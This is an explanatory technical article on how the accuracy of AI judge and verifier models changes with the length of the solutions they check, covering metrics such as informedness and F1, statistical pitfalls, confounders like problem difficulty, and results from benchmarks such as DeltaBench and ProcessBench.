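# How the accuracy of judge models changes with the length of the solutions they check

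## What a judge model checks, and what counts as a long solution

A judge model is an AI model that assesses the output of another model. It may be a large language model, which works with text, or a vision-language model, which also takes images. A verifier is a judge model with the narrower task of deciding whether a solution, or one step in it, is correct. Developers use judge models because human graders are slow and expensive.

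Models used to write brief worked solutions (short chains of thought), but they may now write thousands of words in which they try an approach, drop it, start again and check the result (long chains of thought). A judge that grades brief solutions well may not do as well on long ones. Testing this requires a clear definition of what the judge is checking and what "long" means, since a result for one task or one unit of length may not apply to another.

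### Uses, inputs and outputs

The simplest use of a judge is to grade a model's answers to a test so that developers can compare the totals. Judges are also used in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N solutions to one problem and the solution that the judge scores highest becomes the answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) solved 78.2% of a sample of competition mathematics problems this way. *VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to questions with images, and choosing among eight solutions raised the average score of one large open model by 5.9 points. In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict becomes the reward, so the model under training tends towards whatever the judge accepts. An overlooked error does more damage there than in a test, because training reinforces it.

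*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function that takes an instruction and one or more candidate outputs and returns a score, a preference or a ranking, sometimes with an explanation. The instruction includes the original question, the kind of verdict wanted, and perhaps grading criteria or a reference answer. A vision-language judge also receives the image.

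*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two formats for a judge's verdict, true-or-false and a rating from 0 to 10, on medical and scientific questions. Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, but the ratings were not consistently more accurate. They mainly left fewer answers tied. A judge's usefulness in training is therefore weak evidence of how often it is right.

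### One misread figure, five tasks

Suppose a figure shows a triangle ABC with a point D on side BC and a line from A to D. Labels give 40° for the angle at B and 30° for the angle BAD. Small tick marks across AD and DC indicate that these two segments are equal. The question is how large the angle at C is, and a model answers:

1. The angles of triangle ABD add up to 180°, so angle ADB is 180° − 40° − 30° = 110°.
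2. Angles ADB and ADC lie on a straight line, so angle ADC is 180° − 110° = 70°.
3. The tick marks in the figure show that AD and AC are equal.
4. Triangle ADC is therefore isosceles, and its angles at D and C are equal.
5. Angle C is 70°.

Step 3 is wrong because the marks are on AD and DC. The equal angles are therefore those at A and C, and each is (180° − 70°) / 2 = 55°. Step 3 is a visual premise, a claim about the image that later reasoning relies on. The error can be found only by looking at the figure, since even the solution's angles for the whole triangle, 40°, 70° and 70°, add up to 180°.

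Now take a variant that makes the same mistake at step 3 and then a further one at step 4, where it concludes from AD = AC that the angles at A and C are equal. The two mistakes cancel, and step 5 arrives at 55°. The correct responses of a judge to both versions are these:

| Task | Solution ending in 70° | Variant ending in 55° |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on the final answer | incorrect | correct |
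| Verdict on the whole reasoning | faulty | faulty |
| Choice against a sound solution | the sound solution | the sound solution |
| First error | step 3 | step 3 |
| All errors | step 3; steps 4 and 5 depend on the labelling rule | steps 3 and 4 |

Solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning are common. *PROCESSBENCH* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of error-finding in mathematics, for which experts checked model-written solutions step by step. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error when the problems came from grade school, and 51.8% did in the hardest set, Omni-MATH. These shares are approximate because the team discarded about 30% of solutions for lack of agreement among the experts, but that can't explain such a wide gap. For *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) paired right and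 wrong answers to mathematical questions about images. They also had to drop 40% of the candidates remaining at that stage because the right answer rested on flawed reasoning. If a test labels solutions by their final answers alone, a careful judge that rejects such solutions will be marked wrong.

Choosing between two solutions is easier in one respect, because guessing gives 50% accuracy and the judge doesn't have to locate an error. The choice can still test whether the judge checks the reasoning. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language judges with M-JudgeBench, which includes pairs where both solutions reach the right answer but one contains a planted error, such as a misreading of the image.

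For step-level tasks, the table leaves open whether steps 4 and 5 of the first solution count as errors, since they follow correctly from step 3 but are false of the figure. Zheng and colleagues avoid the question by requiring only the earliest error, or a statement that there is none. Wang and colleagues require every faulty step in VisualProcessBench, their test for image problems. They reason that newer models sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the steps after a first error may still be sound.

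These tasks also differ in how much of a solution the judge has to read. A capable judge can check the answer "70°" by solving the problem itself and comparing results, which would take the same work if the solution had fifty steps instead of five. A judge looking for the first error must check every step up to that point, and it must check all the steps to certify that a solution is sound. So length should matter more for judging the reasoning than for judging the final answer.

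### Critic models and process reward models

A critic model is a general-purpose model that receives the whole solution and a prompt to name the errors in it. It needs no special training, and it has steps 4 and 5 of the example in its input when it assesses step 3. A process reward model (PRM) is trained specifically to score each step, while an outcome reward model is trained to give the whole solution one score. VisualPRM runs as a conversation. The first turn contains the image, the question and step 1, each later turn adds a step, and the model marks each step plus or minus. Its score for step 3 therefore depends only on the image, the question and the first three steps.

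Comparing whole solutions requires combining a PRM's step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, while Wang and colleagues average the step scores.

A "correct" step may also mean different things for the two kinds of verifier. Wang and colleagues labelled their training data automatically by having a model write 16 continuations from each step and counting the step as correct if at least one reached the right final answer. Under that rule, the misreading in step 3 could pass, since the variant shows a continuation that reaches 55° by accident. A critic instructed to find errors has to judge whether the step itself is true, which is a stricter test.

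In practice, the boundary between PRMs and critics is blurred. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes some PRMs that output only a number and others that write a critique before scoring. The step-by-step verifier in *ScalePRM* (2025) reads the complete solution, as a critic would, and then returns a verdict for every step. Training distinguishes the two kinds more reliably than the order of reading does.

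### With and without a reference answer

A judge that knows the answer is 55° can reject the first solution without looking at the triangle. Work on text shows how much such a reference answer helps. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) gave judges 4,530 answers to numerical questions about solar-cell research. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 99.4% of the answers correctly with the reference and 84.9% without it. About 80% of the answers were wrong, so rejecting every answer would have scored almost as well as Claude did without the reference. The small open model Qwen3-14B fell from 88.4% to 55.2% without the reference. These questions require data from hundreds of articles, which no judge can work out by reasoning alone, so the gap is probably larger than for a self-contained geometry problem. But Chen and colleagues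 also found a large gap on 316 long solutions in LongJudgeBench, where the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct. Average accuracy was 0.817 with a reference and 0.549 without one.

A reference answer helps a judge model only if the question has a single right answer. For such questions, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on right and on wrong items) of 0.919 with a reference and 0.645 with no supporting material. When the reference was one of several acceptable texts, balanced accuracy was no higher with it (0.552) than without it (0.565). A proof, or a worked solution that could have taken another route, is closer to this second case than a numerical answer is.

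A judge can also produce its own reference by solving the problem first. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this makes verdicts worse on the questions that the judge gets wrong. A vision-language judge that misreads the tick marks the same way would get 70° and approve the faulty solution.

A judge given a reference answer can compare final answers instead of checking each step. Comparing "70°" with "55°" is no harder after fifty steps than after five, and this comparison accepts the variant whose two errors cancel out. Good results with a reference are therefore weak evidence that a judge can follow a long argument.

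### Tokens, steps and sections

Solution length means the size of the output that the judge checks. The question, the image and any reference add to the judge's input, but they are not part of the solution.

Tokens are the chunks of text, often words or parts of words, that a language model processes one at a time. They are the most neutral unit of length, although counts vary because models divide text differently. Measured in tokens, most research on judges has dealt with short answers. Chen and colleagues found that the average answer length in seven earlier tests of judges ranged from 94 to 446 tokens, compared with about 9,250 in their own LongJudgeBench.

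Steps are closer to what a verifier checks, but someone has to decide where each one ends. Steps are usually divided at line breaks, which models use inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions were split into fragments while others combined several inferences in one step, so they had a language model redo all the divisions. Wang and colleagues limited the solutions in their training data to 12 steps by merging steps evenly, so a 24-step solution becomes 12 steps, each combining two of the originals. Step length varies widely even within a single test. In VisualProcessBench, a quarter of the steps have 13 words or fewer, and another quarter have 67 or more.

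Sections are larger units, made for long chains of thought. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) split each solution at blank lines and then had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each a self-contained sub-task. Solutions in their test, DeltaBench, average 4,418 tokens and 16 sections, so a section averages about 275 tokens, roughly the length of an entire answer in the older tests.

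The triangle solution has five steps, fewer than 80 words, and would make a single section. Putting every equation on its own line might raise the count to ten steps without adding a word. A verbose model could use 600 words for the same five inferences by describing the figure, announcing each step and checking the sums twice. Such padding is normal in a long chain of thought; He and colleagues classed 27% of the reasoning in their solutions as redundant. The choice of unit matters because the suspected causes of a decline in accuracy depend on different units. Accuracy should fall with the number of tokens if the sheer volume of input is the problem, but with the number of steps if single errors get lost among correct steps, however briefly those steps are written.

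### Favouring long answers and misjudging them

A judge model has length bias if it favours longer answers whether or not they are correct. People often confuse this with being less accurate at judging long answers.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) measures length bias on pairs of answers. The bias is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. Zero means no bias, and a positive value means that the judge favours longer answers. This measure does not show how accurate the judge would be on two long answers of equal length.

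A preference for longer answers is not always a fault, since longer answers are often more complete. To separate length from quality, one can look at cases where only length is likely to break a tie. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the judge picked the longer response in 68.7% of the cases where people rated two responses as equal and it did not. *Judging the Judges* (2026) instead tests answers padded with filler and answers cut short. A judge sensitive to quality should prefer the complete answer to the truncated one and should not favour the padded one. Of five judges, Claude came closest to that pattern. With images, detail seems to sway judges more than length itself. In an example from Zou and colleagues, the question asks for the name of the park in a photograph of a bench. The picture does not reveal the name, but the judge prefers the answer that invents one.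 In pairs like this, making the answers equally long weakened the preference for the more informative answer but did not remove it.

In M-JudgeBench, Chen and colleagues test pairs of unequal length and pairs of similar length separately, so a judge's bias towards length can be compared with its accuracy on long solutions. GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 79.4% of pairs where the long solution was right and the short one wrong, but in only 33.5% of the reverse cases, which is a very strong bias towards length. On pairs of similar length written by different models, it was about as accurate with long solutions (59.2%) as with short ones (60.9%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much milder bias (74.5% against 61.2%), but its accuracy on pairs of similar length written by different models dropped from 87.2% for short solutions to 72.5% for long ones. When both solutions in a pair came from the same model, that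 drop shrank to under four points. The short solutions also came from four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the long ones from only two, so the groups differ in more than length.

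## How to measure a verifier's accuracy at each solution length

A simple way to measure how a verifier's accuracy changes with length is to group the solutions by length and count how often the verifier is right in each group. But the share of faulty solutions can change with length, and this shifts the usual measures of accuracy even if the verifier behaves the same. Long solutions also differ from short ones in other ways, such as the difficulty of the problems they answer. A better measure corrects for the share of faulty solutions, but separating the effect of length from that of difficulty requires a better experiment.

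### Length, labels and bins

The evaluator first picks the unit of length that fits the suspected cause, though recording both tokens and steps takes little effort. The count must exclude whatever the verifier writes while checking the solution. *ThinknCheck* (2026) plots a small claim-checking model's accuracy against the length of its own reasoning and finds a peak in the middle. This doesn't measure the effect of solution length, and the pattern may partly reflect difficulty, since harder claims tend to draw longer reasoning.

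Each solution then needs a label, sound or faulty, from a source more reliable than the verifier. Reliable labels are harder to get for hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had three experts check each solution in ProcessBench, their 2024 test of error-finding, and added up to two more when the three disagreed. Among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three experts agreed on 66.7% for grade-school problems but only 47.8% for the hardest set, Omni-MATH, even with reference solutions. If wrong labels are more common among long solutions, the verifier will seem to get worse with length. Suppose half the solutions in a group are faulty, and a verifier rejects 70% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones, a gap of 50 points. If one label in ten is wrong at random, the measured gap shrinks to 40 points.

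Next, the evaluator sorts the solutions into bins by length. Fixed bins (say, under 1,000 tokens, 1,000 to 4,000, and above) let readers compare one test with another, but long solutions are rare, so the top bin may be almost empty. In ProcessBench's Omni-MATH set, about 57 of the 759 faulty solutions (7.5%) and about 10 of the 241 sound ones (4.1%) have 15 steps or more. Bins with equal numbers of solutions avoid this problem. In LongJudgeBench, Chen and colleagues divided each dataset into quarters by length because fixed limits could have left some bins empty or badly unbalanced. However, "long" then means something different in each dataset, and the top quarter can mix solutions of very different lengths. With either method, every bin needs enough of both sound and faulty solutions.

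### Catch rate, false alarm rate and informedness

In each bin, the evaluator calculates two rates. The catch rate is the share of faulty solutions that the verifier rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound solutions that it rejects. Informedness is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, so a perfect verifier scores 1. A verifier that rejects everything has a catch rate and a false alarm rate of 100%, so it scores 0, the same as one that decides by tossing a coin.

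Accuracy and the F1 score mislead because they can change with solution length even when length has no effect on the verifier. For example, a verifier might catch 70% of faulty solutions and reject 20% of sound ones at every length, while 20% of short solutions and 80% of long ones are faulty. Out of 100 short solutions, it would reject 14 of the 20 faulty ones and accept 64 of the 80 sound ones, so it would be right about 78. Out of 100 long solutions, it would reject 56 of the 80 faulty ones and accept 16 of the 20 sound ones, so it would be right about 72.

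F1, the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision, moves the other way. Precision, the share of rejections that are justified, is 14 out of 30 for the short solutions and 56 out of 60 for the long ones. In the table, *p* is the share of faulty solutions, *C* the catch rate and *F* the false alarm rate.

| Measure | Formula | Short (*p* = 0.2) | Long (*p* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | *C* | 0.70 | 0.70 |
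| False alarm rate | *F* | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Informedness | *C* − *F* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | (1 + *C* − *F*) / 2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | *pC* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *F*) | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Precision | *pC* / (*pC* + (1 − *p*)*F*) | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| F1 | 2*pC* / (*p* + *pC* + (1 − *p*)*F*) | 0.56 | 0.80 |

An evaluator would be wrong to conclude from accuracy that the verifier gets worse on long solutions, or from F1 that it gets much better.

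In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in general for using informedness (also called Youden's J) and balanced accuracy, which is the same measure rescaled so that chance is 0.5. In one of their examples, 8.3% of the items violate a safety rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations with a false alarm rate of 15%, and judge B catches 57% with a false alarm rate of 8%. B has the higher accuracy and F1, although A separates the two classes better (informedness of 0.61 against 0.49).

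When a judge estimates how often two models fail, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by the judge's informedness. At an informedness of 0.50, a true difference of 10 points is measured as 5. If informedness falls with length, comparisons between models that write longer solutions will understate the true differences more.

Informedness can stay the same even when a verifier's behaviour changes. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) uses "strictness" for a verifier's overall tendency to accept or reject steps. If a verifier becomes stricter on long solutions, its catch rate might rise from 70% to 90% and its false alarm rate from 20% to 40%. Its informedness would stay at 0.50, but a model trained on its verdicts would lose the reward for twice as many sound solutions. Evaluators should therefore report both rates along with the difference between them.

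In ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues use "F1 score" to mean the harmonic mean of a verifier's accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on sound ones, which differs from the F1 in the table. Their score doesn't depend directly on the share of faulty solutions, which is 52% for the grade-school problems and 76% for Omni-MATH. But it is stricter than a catch rate, because a verifier must identify the step with the earliest error to be counted as correct on a faulty solution. Lucky guesses also become rarer as solutions grow, since a step picked at random is the right one one time in five in a 5-step solution and one time in twenty in a 20-step solution.

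### How many solutions a bin needs

A rate measured on few solutions is imprecise. Its standard error is √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the rate and *n* the number of solutions, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. One of the LongJudgeBench datasets has 316 solutions, so dividing it into quarters by length puts 79 in each bin. At 60% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 79) = 0.055, and the interval extends about 11 percentage points either way. The difference between two bins is less certain because both rates have sampling error, so two such bins would have to differ by about 15 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

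Informedness is even less precise because each of its two rates uses only some of the solutions. If 40 of the 79 solutions are faulty and 39 are sound, the verifier in the example has an informedness of 0.50, give or take 0.19. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 would take about 570 faulty and 570 sound solutions in every bin. ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, but only 1,179 are sound, enough for two bins of that size. Running more judges on the same solutions is not a substitute for more solutions, because an unrepresentative batch of long solutions can skew the results for every judge in the same direction.

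The formula becomes unreliable in small bins. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small tests and found that, with 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula fails completely when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. If a verifier catches all ten faulty solutions in a bin, for example, the formula gives 100% plus or minus zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which uses an adjusted formula so that its width never shrinks to zero. For ten catches out of ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. For two false alarms among ten sound solutions, it runs from 6% to 51%. Omni-MATH has about ten sound solutions with 15 steps or more.

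All these calculations assume that the solutions are independent. Sixteen solutions to one problem give less information about a verifier's accuracy than one solution to each of sixteen problems, because a verifier that misinterprets the problem may misjudge all sixteen. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

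### Incorrect solutions tend to be longer

In the example above, long solutions were more often faulty, which is usually true in practice. ProcessBench contains solutions from open models released in 2024 or earlier, and in all four of its problem sets, faulty solutions have slightly more steps on average than correct ones. The gap is smallest for grade-school problems (5.3 steps for faulty solutions, 5.1 for correct ones) and largest for Omni-MATH (8.6 and 7.4).

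Wrong answers also tend to be longer in reasoning models, which write far more. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong answers on six sets of mathematics problems in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. Errors became more common as answers grew, especially beyond 10,000 tokens. Answers that reached the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, but errors also rose with length among complete answers. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports that wrong answers from the open model Qwen3-8B were longer than right ones on three datasets, and *MolecularIQ* (2026) reports the same for the ten best models on its questions about molecules.

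Wrong answers aren't always longer than right ones. On the hard Korean questions in *KAIO* (2025), most models showed no detectable difference in length between right and wrong answers, and two wrote longer answers when they were right. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong, and Qwen3-32B averaged 10,931 and 6,570. An evaluator therefore can't assume that faulty solutions become more or less common with length, and has to report their share in every length bin.

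Longer solutions tend to be wrong more often, partly because hard problems need longer solutions and cause more errors. But the pattern also holds among answers to the same question. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Hassid, Synnaeve and colleagues (2025) drew 20 answers to each question from each of four reasoning models. Picking the answer with the shortest reasoning beat picking the one with the longest by up to 34.5 points, although harder questions still needed longer reasoning on average.

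*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in most of ten models. The fraction of steps that belong to abandoned attempts predicted errors better than length did. This may be because a struggling model tries more things, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be wrong. Both studies measured the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. A judge often sees only the final write-up, where the link with length may be weaker.

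### Difficulty, authorship and the errors themselves

Informedness corrects for changes in the share of faulty solutions, but not for factors that directly change the catch rate or the false alarm rate, such as problem difficulty. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. The verifiers rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, while their catch rate showed no clear trend. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare results, and on hard problems 39.1% of the false alarms involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

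When longer solutions tend to answer harder problems, a verifier's accuracy can appear to fall steeply with length even if length has no effect. Suppose a verifier rejects 10% of sound solutions to easy problems and 40% of sound solutions to hard ones, whatever their length. If 80% of the short solutions answer easy problems and 80% of the long solutions answer hard ones, the false alarm rate rises from 16% in the short bin to 34% in the long one. If the verifier catches 70% of flawed solutions in both bins, informedness drops from 0.54 to 0.36.

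In practice the link between length and difficulty is looser than in this example. Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026), in *Too long; didn't solve*, gave five models 607 new mathematics problems and compared how often the models failed with the length of each problem author's written solution. The rank correlation was 0.32, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If the logarithms in their regression are natural ones, doubling the length of the author's solution is associated with a failure rate roughly 9 or 10 percentage points higher. This evidence is limited because problems were included only if strong models failed to solve them, so easy ones are scarce, and because the length of a written solution depends partly on its author's style. Still, a correlation of this size is enough to produce a false decline in accuracy with length in a comparison that doesn't control for difficulty,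 and Cabrera and colleagues recommend treating length as a possible confounder in mathematical tests.

The model that wrote the solution can matter even more than the problem. In mathematics, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to weak models contradicting themselves or making obvious mistakes, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Strong reasoning models also tend to write longer solutions. A test that takes its short solutions from older models and its long ones from newer models could therefore show the catch rate falling sharply with length when the real cause is that the errors are harder to spot.

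Longer solutions may also contain more errors, each of which gives the verifier another chance to reject the solution. If a verifier notices each error 40% of the time, independently of the others, it catches 40% of solutions with one error and 78% of those with three. So if longer solutions contain more errors, a verifier could get worse at spotting each one and still catch as many flawed solutions. In ProcessBench, the first error often comes in the opening steps even when the solution is long, so the average long solution has many more steps after its first error than a short one. Error position may or may not affect a verifier's accuracy, but unless a test accounts for it, the effect of a long solution can't be separated from that of an early error.

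### Designs that isolate length

To hold difficulty constant, the evaluator collects many solutions to each problem from one model, has the verifier judge them all, and compares longer with shorter ones within each problem. Feng and colleagues used this method to study the models that write solutions. They took 16 solutions per question, subtracted the question's average from each solution's length and correctness, and correlated the two differences. The same method works for a verifier's verdicts if the evaluator analyses sound and faulty solutions separately.

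Solutions to the same problem still differ in more than length. Longer ones may contain more abandoned attempts, and perhaps more errors or subtler ones. Problems that the writing model always or never solves also contribute less, because their solutions are all sound or all faulty. The pairs of unequal length in M-JudgeBench, from Chen and colleagues, weaken the link between length and correctness but don't remove the other differences.

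An evaluator can control the mistake by planting it. They take a short and a long correct solution to the same problem, make the same mistake in both, and keep the originals to measure false alarms. In the triangle problem, both versions would misread the tick marks. The two errors can't match in both step number and relative position, though. If the error is at step 3 of 5, the error in a 50-step version can go at step 3 or at step 30, which is also 60% of the way through. A careful evaluator would test both.

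If the evaluator leaves the steps after the planted error unchanged, they will contradict the error, and a longer solution will give the verifier more contradictions to notice. Rewriting those steps to follow from the error is more realistic, but it changes much more of the text and perhaps the final answer. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that the rewriting is worthwhile. Contradictions are typical of weak models, so a test full of them will probably overstate how well a verifier does on long solutions from strong models.

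Artificial problems make it easier to control the number and difficulty of steps. *Through the Valley* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) used random arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, which have simple steps and require no special knowledge or choice of method. The paper studied models that write solutions, rather than verifiers. After training on 8,000 long worked examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote about 3,600 tokens per answer instead of 600, and its accuracy fell by 30%. But the training changed the model as well as the length of its answers, so the fall can't be attributed to length alone. A test of verifiers could avoid this problem by generating solutions with any number of steps and altering one result. Such a test would still leave out most of what makes real problems hard to check, including figures that a verifier could misread.

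Adding correct but redundant steps to an existing solution, such as restatements, extra description or repeated calculations, comes closest to changing length alone. The problem, the writer and the error all stay the same. Comparing each solution with its own padded version also makes the result more precise. Suppose a verifier catches 140 of 200 faulty solutions. After padding, it misses 30 that it caught before and catches 10 that it missed, so the catch rate falls from 70% to 60%. The 95% confidence interval for that 10-point drop is about 6 points either way, compared with 9 if the original and padded solutions were two separate sets of 200.

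In a genuine 50-step argument, later steps depend on earlier ones and the verifier has to keep track of them, whereas padding such as repeated sums requires little tracking. A drop in accuracy after padding would show that extra text alone can lower accuracy, but steady accuracy would not show that the verifier can follow a long argument. The evaluator also has to check the padding, because a redundant step that correctly rechecks the faulty one reveals the error, while one that repeats the faulty claim adds a second error. Sound solutions need padding too, in case the verifier rejects more wordy solutions whether or not they contain an error.

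Regression does not require new solutions. It uses the natural variation in an existing test and tries to remove the other influences by calculation. One suitable equation for the probability that a verifier rejects a solution is:

log(P(reject) / P(accept)) = *a* + *b* · faulty + *c* · *L* + *d* · (faulty × *L*) + controls

Here "faulty" is 1 for a faulty solution and 0 for a sound one, and *L* is the logarithm of the solution's length. If *c* is positive, the verifier rejects sound solutions more often as they get longer. If *d* is negative, it gets worse at telling faulty solutions from sound ones as length increases. The controls would include the model that wrote the solution, a separate baseline for each problem, and a measure of difficulty if the baselines don't already account for it. Zhou and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how often 15 models solved it in 64 attempts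 each. The equation gives results in log-odds, so the evaluator should convert them into catch rates and false alarm rates at a few lengths.

Regression can adjust only for factors the evaluator has measured, and it adjusts poorly for those measured poorly. Cabrera and colleagues allowed each model its own baseline and sensitivity to length but included no term for topic or level, and they describe their result as an association rather than an effect. If a test has very few short solutions to hard problems, the regression has to extrapolate. Extra length may itself lead to more errors, so controlling for the number of errors could remove part of the effect under study.

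The equation also assumes that accuracy only rises or only falls with length, which may be false. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) tested human checkers on correct and incorrect model responses of three lengths, with a separate baseline for each question. People were most accurate on the medium responses, and they recognised between 25% and 54% of the incorrect ones, depending on length. A single slope would have missed that peak, so plotting the bins before fitting a line is safer.

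## What text judges do as solutions grow longer

Two benchmarks test judges on long text and report the results by length. In DeltaBench, judges look for errors in long chains of thought, and critic models score lower as the chains grow longer. In LongJudgeBench, judges rate or compare long documents, and accuracy falls with length on three of six datasets. Neither benchmark holds the problem and the writer constant, so these declines may have causes other than length.

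### Finding errors in long chains of thought

He and colleagues built DeltaBench in 2025 from the output of three reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. It has 1,236 solutions: 562 in mathematics, 373 in programming, 154 in the natural sciences and 147 in general reasoning. They range from 180 to 13,246 tokens and from 2 to 53 sections. The team first used automatic checks to select solutions that were probably wrong. Human annotators with degrees in the relevant subjects then marked which sections contained errors and which were useful. DeltaBench measures how well a judge separates faulty sections from sound ones inside a flawed solution. Since nearly all the solutions are faulty, it provides little evidence of how often a judge rejects a sound one.

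Each critic model read a whole solution and listed the sections it considered faulty. He et al. calculated an F1 score for each solution and averaged these scores (the macro-F1). GPT-4-turbo did best with 40.8%. It caught 57% of the faulty sections, and 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. GPT-4o scored 30.9%, and the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview scored 28.4% and 27.0%. Listing every faulty section is harder than rejecting a solution, which requires finding only one real error. GPT-4-turbo found at least one in 69% of the solutions. Some low scores also had little to do with checking ability, because models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often solved the problem themselves instead of criticising the solution.

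The team also tested six PRMs, counting a section as flagged if its score was more than one standard deviation below the average of all scores. The best PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, reached an F1 of 29.2%, and four of the six scored between 2% and 12%.

When He and colleagues plotted F1 against length, the critic models scored highest on solutions of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly lower at 4,000 to 7,000. The PRMs scored lower overall but stayed roughly level. He and colleagues attribute the difference to critics processing the whole solution at once, while PRMs process it section by section. If they are right, long input causes the critics' decline and processing a solution in sections avoids it, but other explanations are possible for both curves.

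### What F1 does as sections multiply

Suppose a judge flags 60% of faulty sections and 20% of sound ones, whatever the solution's length. In a solution with 8 sections, 2 of them faulty, it flags on average 1.2 faulty sections and 1.2 sound ones. Over many such solutions, its F1 is about 0.55. In a solution with 24 sections, also with 2 faulty, it flags on average 1.2 faulty sections and 4.4 sound ones. Its F1 over many of these longer solutions is about 0.32, roughly two-fifths lower, even though it flags faulty and sound sections at the same rates as before.

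A judge that flags every section without reading anything scores lower on the long solution too. Its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of faulty sections, which gives 0.40 for the short solution and 0.15 for the long one. Neither drop occurs if errors increase in step with sections, so that 6 of the 24 are faulty. If long solutions have proportionally fewer faulty sections, some of the critics' decline comes from the F1 measure. He and colleagues do not report the share of faulty sections at each length alongside their curves, so the decline is hard to interpret.

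The PRMs' scores may have stayed flat as solutions grew longer because they were already too low to fall much further (a floor effect). *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran newer judges on DeltaBench, and its published rates imply that about 11% of sections count as faulty, or just under two in an average solution of 16 sections. A judge that flagged every section would then get an F1 of about 20%, and four of the six PRMs scored below that.

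Those four scores depend partly on the cut-off for flagging a section. The smaller of two Skywork PRMs had an F1 of only 3%, yet the section it scored lowest was faulty in 32% of solutions, far more often than a section picked at random would be. He and colleagues also tried flagging the lowest 5% of all scores, which raised the best PRM's F1 from 29.2% to 46.5%, above every critic model. They consider the higher figure an overestimate because the rule makes each PRM flag a fixed proportion of sections, however many are faulty. Even so, the cut-off alone changed F1 by 17 points, so the gap between PRMs and critics is weak evidence about their abilities. The level curve is also weak evidence that PRMs stay accurate on longer solutions, because low scores cannot fall much. The two best PRMs, both from the Qwen family, scored above 20%, however, and could have fallen somewhat.

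A test with equal numbers of correct and faulty steps avoids most of these problems, because guessing then gives 50% at any length. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew one such sample from DeltaBench and another from PRM800K, a human-labelled collection of shorter mathematical solutions. Judges saw each solution only up to the step in question. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy was 68.5% on PRM800K and 49.9% on DeltaBench, no better than guessing. A Qwen PRM scored 73.6% on PRM800K and 58.5% on DeltaBench. It caught 73% of the faulty steps on PRM800K but only 27% on DeltaBench, where it accepted 90% of the correct steps.

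So checking solutions step by step did not keep this PRM accurate on long chains of thought. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the two collections also differ in their problems and in the models that wrote the solutions. The Qwen PRM was also trained on PRM800K, which gave it an advantage there.

### Newer models on DeltaBench

The judges in the original test date from 2025 or earlier. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a macro-F1 of 47.2% for GPT-5.4 and 43.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 38% to 40% individually and 47.9% when they debated their findings. These are modest gains over GPT-4-turbo's 40.8%, and Wang and colleagues attribute part of them to their more detailed prompt.

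The same judges did much better on Hard2Verify, a set of recent competition problems with solutions. These solutions average about 2,000 tokens, less than half the average in DeltaBench.

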